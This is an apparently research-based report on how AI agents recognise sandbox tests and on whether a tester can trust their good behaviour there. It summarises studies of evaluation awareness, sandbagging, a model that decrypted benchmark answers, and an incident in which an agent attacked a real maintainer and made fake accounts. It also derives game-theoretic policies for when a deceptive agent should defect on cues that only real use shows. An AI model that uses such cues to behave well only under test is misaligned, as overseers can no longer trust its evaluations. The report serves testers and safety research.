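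Sampling error also affects what Bob should do. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies players whose mixed strategy is seen only through a limited number of actions, by an observer who treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The strategy that would be best under perfect observation often lies exactly on a threshold, where a small sampling error can change the observer's response. In one example, a player who stays on the threshold has an expected payoff of 0 instead of 0.5, however many actions the observer sees. The paper shows that the player does better by moving slightly to the safe side of the threshold, and that this move should shrink as the number of observations grows.

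Suppose Alice runs Bob's robot 30 times and trusts it if it cooperates at least 25 times (83.3%). A robot with exactly that cooperation rate would fail the test 38% of the time, so Bob does better with a rate of about 90%, which fails only 7% of the time and leaves Alice with nearly 8 before fees. Her imprecise test therefore protects her better than a perfect measurement would, but this too depends on her committing to the threshold. If she could work out that Bob had chosen 90%, she would attribute a bad sample to chance and trust the robot anyway, and Bob could then lower the rate.

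### When the arithmetic applies

All these figures assume that each run is an independent draw from the same policy. If Alice runs the robot 299 times with the same seed and inputs, she has only one observation. If the robot remembers earlier runs, it may behave differently in later ones, so she has to reset it each time. She also has to test it at the settings it will use in the real encounter. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave inconsistent answers on 5% of requests at temperature 0 and 24% at temperature 1.

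A clean record in one kind of situation, such as small deals, is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another. Larsen found that 89% of requests about copyrighted material got unstable answers, compared with none of those about self-harm. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives a strategic reason for such differences. An agent tested in several scenarios may behave well in one to get the chance to behave badly in another.

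Drawing the test cases at random from the deals that the robot will face helps, but the results bound only its average defection rate. If the robot defects in one situation in a thousand, 299 random runs have a 26% chance of including that situation. That situation could be the one with the most money at stake, so Alice should also run enough separate tests on large deals.

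## Finding out whether the opponent can recognise the test

Alice learns little from 299 clean runs if the copy of Bob's robot recognised them all as tests. Recognition can mislead her only if the copy can tell a sandbox run from a real encounter, does so unprompted, and acts differently as a result. A model might always answer correctly when asked whether it is in a test and still cooperate at the same rate in tests and real encounters, in which case its ability to recognise tests would not distort her results.

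The most direct test would compare how often the opponent cooperates in the sandbox and in real encounters, but outsiders rarely have records of real encounters. Most researchers have therefore measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell testing from real use, or counted how often models mention tests in their reasoning. Nearly all of this work concerns safety tests and benchmarks, not games.

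### Telling a test from real use

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and quotes the earlier benchmark's best results as an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

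Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each transcript they asked up to five two-choice questions, such as whether the output would go to somebody who needed it or to somebody who would score it. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1, but a fixed set like this can understate the AUROC of other models by up to 0.08. So Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model from a list of 20.

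All 12 models did much better than chance across 13 benchmarks, with AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. Anthropic's three models scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, OpenAI's three scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All three companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

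If the scores of tests and of real cases both follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could classify about 81% of cases correctly, and one with 0.76 about 69%. These percentages are this report's own rough conversion. A current model in Bobble's position would therefore probably recognise many sandbox runs, but it would also make many mistakes.

Many of the mistakes are false alarms. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions. The average score was about 0.5, and the models answered "test" about half the time. AUROC doesn't measure these false alarms, because it depends only on which transcripts score higher than others. Because of them, an agent that cooperates whenever it suspects a test would also cooperate in quite a few real deals.

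The same experiment exposed a flaw in earlier measurements. Collections of real conversations usually mix the output of several models, and each model's style affects the verdict. Every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, scoring them on average 0.155 lower than the other models' sessions. Which model wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none, and could change the ranking of the judges. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with the judge's own model didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and they apply a small statistical correction where there are too few.

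They treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This limit holds only if models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether models hide what they know. Asking may also make a model suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't. If the question raises every score equally, the AUROC stays the same, but it might raise the scores of doubtful cases more than those of obvious ones.

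The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive behind some realistic coding and office tasks was to measure a model, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always gave the answer that pointed to a test. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain real work. A sandboxed deal is likely to be ambiguous in the same way.

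### Signs of the distinction inside a network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a distinction between testing and real use in its internal activations, without asking the model anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of short prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations that the two prompts produced, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. A new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction, a method known as a linear probe.

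In every model, at least one layer separated real chat messages from the questions of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. However, choosing the best layer inflates this result, and the AUROC was below 0.5 at several other layers. The probe may also have partly picked up differences in topic and style between the chat messages and the benchmark questions. In the two Olmo models, whose developers published intermediate versions, the separation existed before any fine-tuning and became clearer after the models were trained on example answers.

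The internal signal of test awareness grows predictably with size in four families of open models, according to a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues that both Li and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues cite. Signs of awareness in what models write don't follow size as closely, so Alice can't judge an agent's awareness from its parameter count. Heidari and colleagues used a second model to check 3,000 answers from each of the six models for such signs. They appeared in 3.2% of Olmo's answers at 7 billion parameters and 6.1% at 32 billion, but Qwen3's rate was about the same at 8 and 32 billion, and the largest model, Nemotron, had the lowest rate, at 0.17%.

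### What a model notices without being asked

A model that could recognise a test may work on a deal without ever considering whether it is being tested. Reading its reasoning, the text it produces before it answers, is one way to check, but this has become less reliable as models have improved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Claude in this way. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote its figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, who work at AISI, have since published similar figures for a newer model:

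| Model | Recognised the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (different tests) | 45% | 2% |

Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was less aware of them. Opus 4.6 may rarely have thought about tests until somebody asked, or it may have recognised them silently. The difference matters to a simulator because only silent recognition could affect what the copy does.

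Donnelly and colleagues built a model to study silent recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. The resulting model produced the sign on almost all questions from two standard quizzes and on about 15% of real chat messages. When told in its instructions that it was not being evaluated, it produced the sign less than 1% of the time in every set of prompts. The sign therefore seems to reflect how the model interprets its situation, and it appears even when the reasoning doesn't mention evaluation.

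They then tried to predict the sign from the network's activations, using tools built on the original Qwen model. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66. A method that translates activations into words reached 0.72 with the best of its 22 readings, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. On one of the four sets, none of these did clearly better than chance.

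One of the ten probes was built from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. It had separated benchmark questions from chat in their models, but at the position where the other probes worked best, its median at predicting the sign was 0.49. Separating two kinds of text is evidently easier than telling whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. Heidari and colleagues also found that the probe's score for a prompt was hardly related to whether the model went on to mention a test, and for most of the models a random direction did about as well. So even if Bobble hands over the weights, Alice can't yet rely on these tools to detect when the model recognises a test without saying so.

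### When models look for the grader

How often a model reasons about being tested also depends on its training and on what it stands to gain. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) tracked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through a part of its training that preceded any safety training. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), o3 mentioned being in such a test 2% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end, although this part of its training contained no such tests. By the end, it had also begun to reason about hidden checks, graders and rewards. In one scenario, it reasoned that it could lie because nobody could check its answers, and then that a hidden evaluation might catch it.

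In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned about the evaluation a good deal more as training went on. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block deployment, so the model had no reason to do badly on purpose, and its reasoning about the evaluation didn't increase. This should concern Alice, since Bobble's agent has a good reason to wonder whether it is being watched. A test with nothing at stake could understate how much the agent thinks about tests when $150,000 is at stake.

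Such reasoning is much rarer in real use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The models showed no awareness of their actual setting in any of the confirmed cases.

A model that recognises a test sometimes acts on that knowledge. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model was searching the web for hard-to-find facts and, though nobody had suggested it was being tested, worked out that its question came from a benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

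The newest system card suggests that test awareness is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic reports signs of it in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and the transcript counts only if the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema complains that the card doesn't give the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better in tests than elsewhere, or by how much.

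### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Researchers can test whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing its belief that it is being tested and keeping everything else the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk about findings at Apollo Research and elsewhere, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and injecting such awareness reduced it. An opponent that recognises the sandbox may therefore behave better there than in the real interaction. The talk also covers an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which researchers suppressed activation patterns linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more.

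Other experiments found weaker or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that the effect differed between models in size and even in direction. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or removed such remarks, and found at most small changes in the answers.

Part of the disagreement may come from not separating an agent's belief that it is being tested from its belief about what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. They did better when the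 stated purpose was correct and worse when it was wrong.

They also had comparable decisions from real use, which most researchers lack. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. An agent trying to impress its examiners would do better in the tests. In a deal, a copy might cooperate if it thinks Alice is checking its honesty, and cheat if it thinks she is measuring how much money it can make. An honest agent could therefore fail her test because it misunderstood the test's purpose.

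A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%. The line reveals what the test is for as well as that it is a test, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

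Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, against about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. A sandbox test would fail against an opponent that behaved this way. The evidence is thin, though. It includes only one ordinary task, and peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

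### An agent that ignored evidence that its target was real

Some agents behave badly despite clear signs that the consequences are real. The most detailed evidence comes from an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as invented characters in the exercise.

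Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident to find out whether the model attacked because it believed this. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated the outside world's responses. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anybody.

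With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but it didn't attack any less. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm.

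The reasoning that accompanied the attacks was often poor. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever would let it finish its task.

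For a simulator, interviewing the copy is a poor substitute for watching it act, since Mythos 5 didn't act as sensibly as it answered questions. Bad behaviour in a sandbox is also worth taking seriously even if the copy wrote that nothing was real, because that belief may be an excuse rather than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the same to evaluators. However, the replay was itself a simulation, so it can't show for certain what the model would have done to somebody it was sure was real.

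The researchers also built 100 new scenarios to see whether the problem was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine how much of the improvement is real.

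### Watched, or just simulated

A sandbox run could make the opponent look better or worse than it is, depending on what the copy suspects. A copy that thinks somebody is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks its world is fake, it may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anybody, and behave worse.

Every website and service in the 100 scenarios was an imitation, and the imitations were good enough to mislead most models much of the time. Most models considered that the services might be simulated in more than half of their runs, but all except GPT-6 Astra wrote more often that they were real. Mythos 5 at one point examined a security certificate and concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but at another point decided that the whole site was an imitation.

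GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and under 10% for the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the replay because it was too likely to see through it. An agent that manages money would also have to make tool calls, to a bank or an exchange, and Alice's sandbox would have to fabricate the results.

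### How far this carries over to deals

None of the studies above measures whether an agent cooperates more in a game or negotiation when it suspects a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya come closest, because one of their scenarios is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They give the model instructions that push it strongly towards a goal, then look for strategic deception in pursuit of a higher score. They count the model's references to graders and rewards across this and four other scenarios, but they don't compare how often it cooperates when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

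The general findings probably carry over: newer models recognise tests more often, their reasoning doesn't always show it, and the effect on behaviour varies from model to model. The specific numbers probably don't carry over, because some tests are easier to recognise than others. Many benchmarks have an obvious format, such as a question with four lettered answers, while a sandboxed deal can look like ordinary business. But if the deal is presented as a bare table of payoffs, it is something an agent would hardly ever meet outside an experiment.

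It is also harder to predict how suspicion would change the agent's behaviour in a donation game than in a safety test, where a model can usually guess what the examiners want to see. A copy that knows its donation game is a test might think it should cooperate, show that it can't be exploited, or earn as much as possible for its owner. Based on the evidence from Hsu and Arnesen, this guess could matter more than recognising the test.

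The biggest difference is that the agent's owner may be working against the test. Li and colleagues questioned models as their developers released them and deliberately didn't train them to detect evaluations, so their upper limit doesn't apply to an agent whose owner has trained it to. Bobble could fine-tune its agent on examples of sandboxes and real deals, or mention in the prompt that most clients run a test first.

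Training a model to behave differently in tests is feasible. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code during evaluations and leave it out in real use. Donnelly and colleagues' own model shows that training can also remove nearly all mention of being tested from the model's reasoning. Both groups chose harmless signals, but a dishonest owner could presumably train a model to be honest only when it recognises a test. The owner would have to train it on realistic deals. On tool-use tasks, which differed from its training data, Donnelly and colleagues' model gave its signal in at most about 6% of cases, even when they told it that it was being evaluated.

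### What the simulator can check

If Alice has a copy of the agent and some records of its real deals, she can measure how well it recognises the test. She shows the copy a mixture of sandbox and real transcripts, asks it several differently worded questions about each, and calculates the AUROC. The real transcripts should come from the same agent, to control for the effect of writing style that Li and colleagues found. A result near 0.5 (chance) would be reassuring if the answers are honest. A high result shows that the copy can recognise the test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or that it would cheat.

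She can also test whether telling the agent it is being tested changes its behaviour. In half of the runs she adds a line stating that this is a test of honesty, in the other half she adds a line stating that the deal is real, and she compares the cooperation rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85%, she would need about 140 runs of each kind (an original calculation, at the usual 5% significance level). A third group, with a line stating that this is a test of profit, would show whether the agent is reacting to being tested or to what it thinks the test is for.

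If the copy behaves very differently depending on what Alice tells it, that is strong evidence that its good behaviour in the sandbox can't be trusted. A lack of difference is harder to interpret, because the copy may behave the same way everywhere, or it may ignore what Alice tells it and rely on other cues. An agent trained to recognise sandboxes would have good reason to ignore a line of text that any tester could write.

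## Working out when recognising a test makes defection pay

An agent that suspects it is or isn't in a sandbox must decide whether to act on that suspicion. If it mistakes a test for the real interaction and defects, it loses the deal. Game theorists have worked out when defecting is worth that risk, and their results also show which clues Alice should worry about.

### The two extremes

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company with a new coding assistant. The company gives the assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if none of the code it writes has a security hole. Users then give it 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to plant security holes once released.

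A strategic agent would choose its defection rate with the tests in mind, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the rate were fixed. A simple argument for safety assumes a fixed rate, such as a misaligned assistant that plants a vulnerability in 1% of tasks whatever the circumstances. That assistant would complete 1,000 tests without planting one less than once in 20,000 tries, so a clean record would be nearly conclusive.

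If the agent can always recognise a test, it cooperates in all 1,000 and can then defect in all 10,000 real tasks. A clean record tells the company nothing about its intentions, and the estimate stays at 50%. (The tests still show that the agent is able to write secure code.)

If the agent can never recognise a test and remembers nothing from one task to the next, it has to defect at the same rate p in tests and in real use. Suppose it gains 1 each time it defects in real use and nothing when it cooperates. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then expects to gain 10,000p. Its overall expected gain is the product of the two, which is highest at p = 1/1,001, or about one defection in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, it passes about 37% of the time and then defects about ten times in real use. After a clean record, the company should lower its estimate that the agent is a defector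 from 50% to about 27%. With 10,000 tests, an agent using its new best rate would still pass about 37% of the time, but it would then defect only about once.

These figures depend heavily on what the agent gets from cooperating. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an agent that gains even a thousandth as much from cooperating as from defecting does best to cooperate every time. Most commercial agents probably gain at least that much, since their owners profit from honest deals too. An agent that loses as much by cooperating as it gains by defecting will defect about half the time, and the company will almost certainly catch it.

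However, an agent may be able to do harm that the tester doesn't notice, such as buying Alice's shares at a slightly bad price from a friend of Bobble's. Kovařík and colleagues call this pretending, and a misaligned agent that can pretend never has a reason to cooperate honestly. If pretending is worth at least a thousandth as much to the agent as outright theft, the agent will pretend in all 1,000 tests and pass them.

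### When the agent can sometimes tell

Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. Kovařík and colleagues take their model of partial recognition from an appendix to the working paper by Chen and colleagues. On each task, the agent either sees nothing informative or sees a sign that appears only in tests or only in real use, so it knows whether it is being tested.

After a sign of a test the agent should cooperate, and after a sign of real use it should defect. The hard case is when it sees neither. Let p be the chance that a test contains a test-only sign and q the chance that a real task contains a real-only sign. The agent gains G by defecting in the real task, loses L by cooperating in it, and must pass N tests to get there. When it sees no sign, Chen and colleagues show that its best probability of cooperating is

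N/(N + 1) × G/(G + L) × 1/(1 − q) − 1/(N + 1) × p/(1 − p),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1.

The first term grows with q. An agent that expects a clear sign in real use can treat its absence as evidence of a test, so it cooperates and waits. The second term grows with p. If most tests contain a recognisable sign, its absence suggests real use, so the agent may as well defect. Kovařík and colleagues call these two policies waiting for a green flag and waiting for a yellow one.

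The table applies the model to the earlier agent that gains 9 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. The third row uses a second model from the same appendix, in which the agent always gets a hint that can be wrong. The percentages and AUROCs were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

| What the agent can observe | AUROC | Passes 10 tests | Passes 30 tests | Passes 100 tests |
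|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 13% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| A sign in 90% of tests, never in real use | 0.95 | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| A hint that is right 80% of the time in both | 0.80 | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| A sign in 20% of real tasks, never in tests | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent in the last row is much worse at telling tests from real use than the two above it, but it is the only one that running more tests can't catch. It cooperates unless it sees its sign, so it passes every test and defects in 20% of real tasks. It loses 1 in the other 80%, but its overall expected gain is still 1.

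If the sign appeared in fewer than 10% of real tasks, this agent would lose more than it gained by waiting for it. It would also have to defect at random, and enough tests would then expose it. In general the cut-off is L/(G + L). The coding assistant loses nothing by cooperating, so its cut-off is zero. If one real task in 1,000 contains a sign that no test does, the assistant can wait for that sign, be certain to pass all 1,000 tests and still defect about ten times. Its AUROC for telling tests from real tasks would be 0.5005, which no evaluator could distinguish from guessing.

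The agent in the second row recognises most tests, but it can be caught by a test that doesn't show the sign. With ten tests, it defects whenever the sign is missing, so it passes only if all ten show it. With 100 tests, it cooperates about 80% of the time when it sees no sign, but the tester still usually catches it.

The agent with the fallible hint cooperates 83% of the time when faced with 100 tests, even if the hint points to real use, because a fifth of tests produce the same hint. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove the odd result that, with enough tests and the payoffs they examine, the tester benefits if the agent gets better at recognising real use. Deployment is then worth more to the agent, so it behaves better in order to be deployed.

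The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose that every observation the agent could make in real use has some minimum chance of appearing in each test, and that the agent would rather not be deployed than always cooperate. With enough tests, a tester who deploys the agent only if it cooperates in every test will almost surely catch it defecting, however good its hints are on average. This is because an agent that prefers deployment must plan to defect after at least one kind of observation, and that observation will keep appearing in the tests.

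Alice may need a very large number of tests. If the agent defects only after an observation that appears in one test in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it defect. If the observation never appears in tests, she can only limit what the agent is able to do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) takes this approach and examines how much information and discretion a person should give an AI that may want to hurt them. Alice applies such a limit when she trusts Bob's robot only partially.

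### What a clue is worth in the donation game

In the donation game, the trade-off reduces to a single ratio. The condition below is original to this report. It assumes that the opponent maximises only its expected payoff and faces a simulator that follows the ε-grounded FairBot rule.

Suppose the opponent makes some observation o, such as a file name or an unusually quick reply. Let S(o) be the chance of observing it in a sandbox run and R(o) the chance of observing it in the real encounter. The opponent is deciding whether to cooperate whenever it observes o:

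- Cooperating costs it c in the real encounter, so the expected cost is c × R(o).
- Cooperating in the sandbox makes the simulator cooperate, unless it would have cooperated without simulating, so the expected benefit is b(1 − ε) × S(o).

Defecting on o therefore pays exactly when

R(o)/S(o) > b(1 − ε)/c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the observation has to be more than 2.85 times as likely in the real encounter as in the sandbox for defection to pay. With b = 10, the threshold rises to 9.5. An uninformative observation has a ratio of 1, which gives the earlier condition for cooperating with an ε-grounded FairBot.

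Weak clues are therefore worthless to the opponent. In the donation game, an opponent with one hint that is right 70% of the time should ignore it, since the ratio is only 2.3. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) also treats "test or real use" as a hidden fact that an agent may infer, but it assumes a worst-case agent that can exploit any information about that fact, which is a sensible precaution for an evaluator.

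A hint that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, and whether the opponent should act on it depends on the stakes. At b = 10 the opponent should still ignore the hint, and the simulator gets the full 9 from mutual cooperation. At b = 3 the opponent should act on the hint, so it cooperates in 90% of sandbox runs and defects in 90% of real encounters. The simulator then gets about −0.6, and would have done better to defect without running a test.

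Most agents will have hints of varying strength, and they need to act only on the strongest. Suppose the evidence in sandbox runs and in real encounters follows two bell curves of the same width. The table shows the opponent's best policy for the lowest and highest AUROCs that Li and colleagues measured:

| AUROC | b | Defects in sandbox runs | Defects in real encounters | Simulator's payoff | Payoff if the opponent could recognise nothing |
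|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 3 | 6% | 29% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 3 | 7% | 60% | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.76 | 10 | 0.3% | 4% | 8.6 | 9 |
| 0.89 | 10 | 2% | 33% | 5.7 | 9 |

Even if the opponent uses its hints this well, the simulator still does better by running the test than by defecting outright, though only slightly at b = 3 and an AUROC of 0.89. The bell curves are a convenient assumption, and the result depends on their tails. Two agents with the same AUROC can behave very differently if one of them occasionally sees conclusive evidence about whether it is being tested.

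For this reason, Alice should look for rare clues that reveal a real encounter before she worries about average accuracy. Suppose a live confirmation code from a bank appears in 2% of real encounters and never in the sandbox. Using the code to distinguish real encounters from simulated ones gives an AUROC of only 0.51, but the opponent can safely defect every time it sees the code. If all encounters have the same stakes, the simulator loses little, since its payoff at b = 3 falls from 2 to 1.94. But if the bank issues codes only for its largest transfers, that 2% could include most of the money.

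Bobble's agent has a stronger incentive to defect, because it gains an extra 125 by stealing and loses only 25 if it fails the test. If Alice copies the result of a single run, the agent gains on average by defecting on a rare observation even if that observation is up to five times as common in the sandbox as in the real deal. If she requires more clean runs, the observation must be more common in the real deal than in the sandbox by a factor of about a fifth of the number of runs, which is 1 with five runs and 10 with fifty. More runs don't help if the agent defects only on an observation that the sandbox never produces.

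### How hard the best policy is to find

The examples so far have short formulas, but the problem is harder for an agent that faces several kinds of test and several real tasks. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* calls such situations simulation problems and includes them in a benchmark for optimisation software.

In the simplest example, the agent gets 10 for the action the simulator dislikes and 1 for the one it wants. The simulator runs a test with probability 4/5. If the agent passes, the simulator runs a second test with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent. An agent that always defects is deployed only if it isn't tested, so its expected payoff is 2, while one that always cooperates gets 1. The best policy is to cooperate about 55% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.43 (an original calculation from the example's payoffs). So even two uncertain tests can lead an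 agent to cooperate more than half the time when defecting would gain it ten times as much. Nine certain tests would make it cooperate every time.

The larger problems involve several scenarios and rounds, with up to about four million decision points and outcomes. Finding the best policy means maximising a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. This is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly. Gurobi, a commercial program that proves its answer is the best possible, took more than an hour and a half on a simulation problem with 66,000 decision points and outcomes. It didn't finish within four hours on any simulation problem with more than about 100,000.

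A simulator shouldn't count on this difficulty to stop an agent from finding a policy that exploits it, because simple methods that improve a policy step by step did very well. They reached the true optimum on every simulation problem that Gurobi solved, usually within seconds, and the fastest of them took seven minutes on the largest. On a problem with 540,000 points, the best policy Gurobi found in four hours was worth 6.41 to the agent, while the simple methods found one worth 8.54. These methods can fail badly on specially constructed problems, and they need a complete description of the tests and payoffs, which a simulator can try to keep secret.

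### Whether real agents behave like this

Current models may not optimise in this way. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) finds that leading models can act at a very low rate when told the rate, but fail without help when they have to work out the best rate themselves. Weaker models can react to cues about testing in ways that make no strategic sense. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 35 open models on harmful requests and varied how the situation was framed. Calling it hypothetical made a few mid-sized models more willing to comply. Stressing that it was real or that it would be graded made models less willing across the board, although a strategic agent would treat those two cues as opposites.

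The objection is strongest against policies that need careful randomisation, such as defecting once in 1,000 tasks. It is weaker against a policy of cooperating unless a particular sign appears, which needs no randomisation or arithmetic. This is also the policy that extra tests can't catch.

The agent's owner can also work out the policy for it. Companies have done this with much simpler machines. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also cite HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

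Selection can produce the same pattern without anybody planning it. In another of their examples, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to remove fast replicators by measuring replication in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in the others. Training that penalises bad behaviour only where someone checks can similarly reward a network for behaving differently when tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that test-dependent behaviour arising from training pressure alone is no longer hypothetical.

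Some models have also reasoned explicitly about tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was whether it would answer wrongly on purpose, and submitted the correct ones. Because this suspicion led it to behave as its testers wanted, they couldn't infer what it would have done otherwise.

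## Making the test and the real encounter look alike

The safest clue for a dishonest agent to act on is one that appears in real encounters and never in tests. To remove such clues, the simulator has to make the sandbox and the real encounter look the same to the agent. Kovarik and colleagues consider the objections that this is impossible in principle and that it is impossible in practice.

### Whether a perfect match is possible

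One objection in principle is that a simulated mind might not be conscious, so a conscious agent would know it isn't in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues reply that this argument is usually about humans. An AI agent is a computation whether or not its deal is real, and it perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, which a simulator could in principle copy exactly. Even if some future conscious AI could always tell the difference, many simpler agents already go through tests that they can't distinguish from real encounters. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether an agent can be advanced enough to do a particular task and still simple enough to simulate convincingly.

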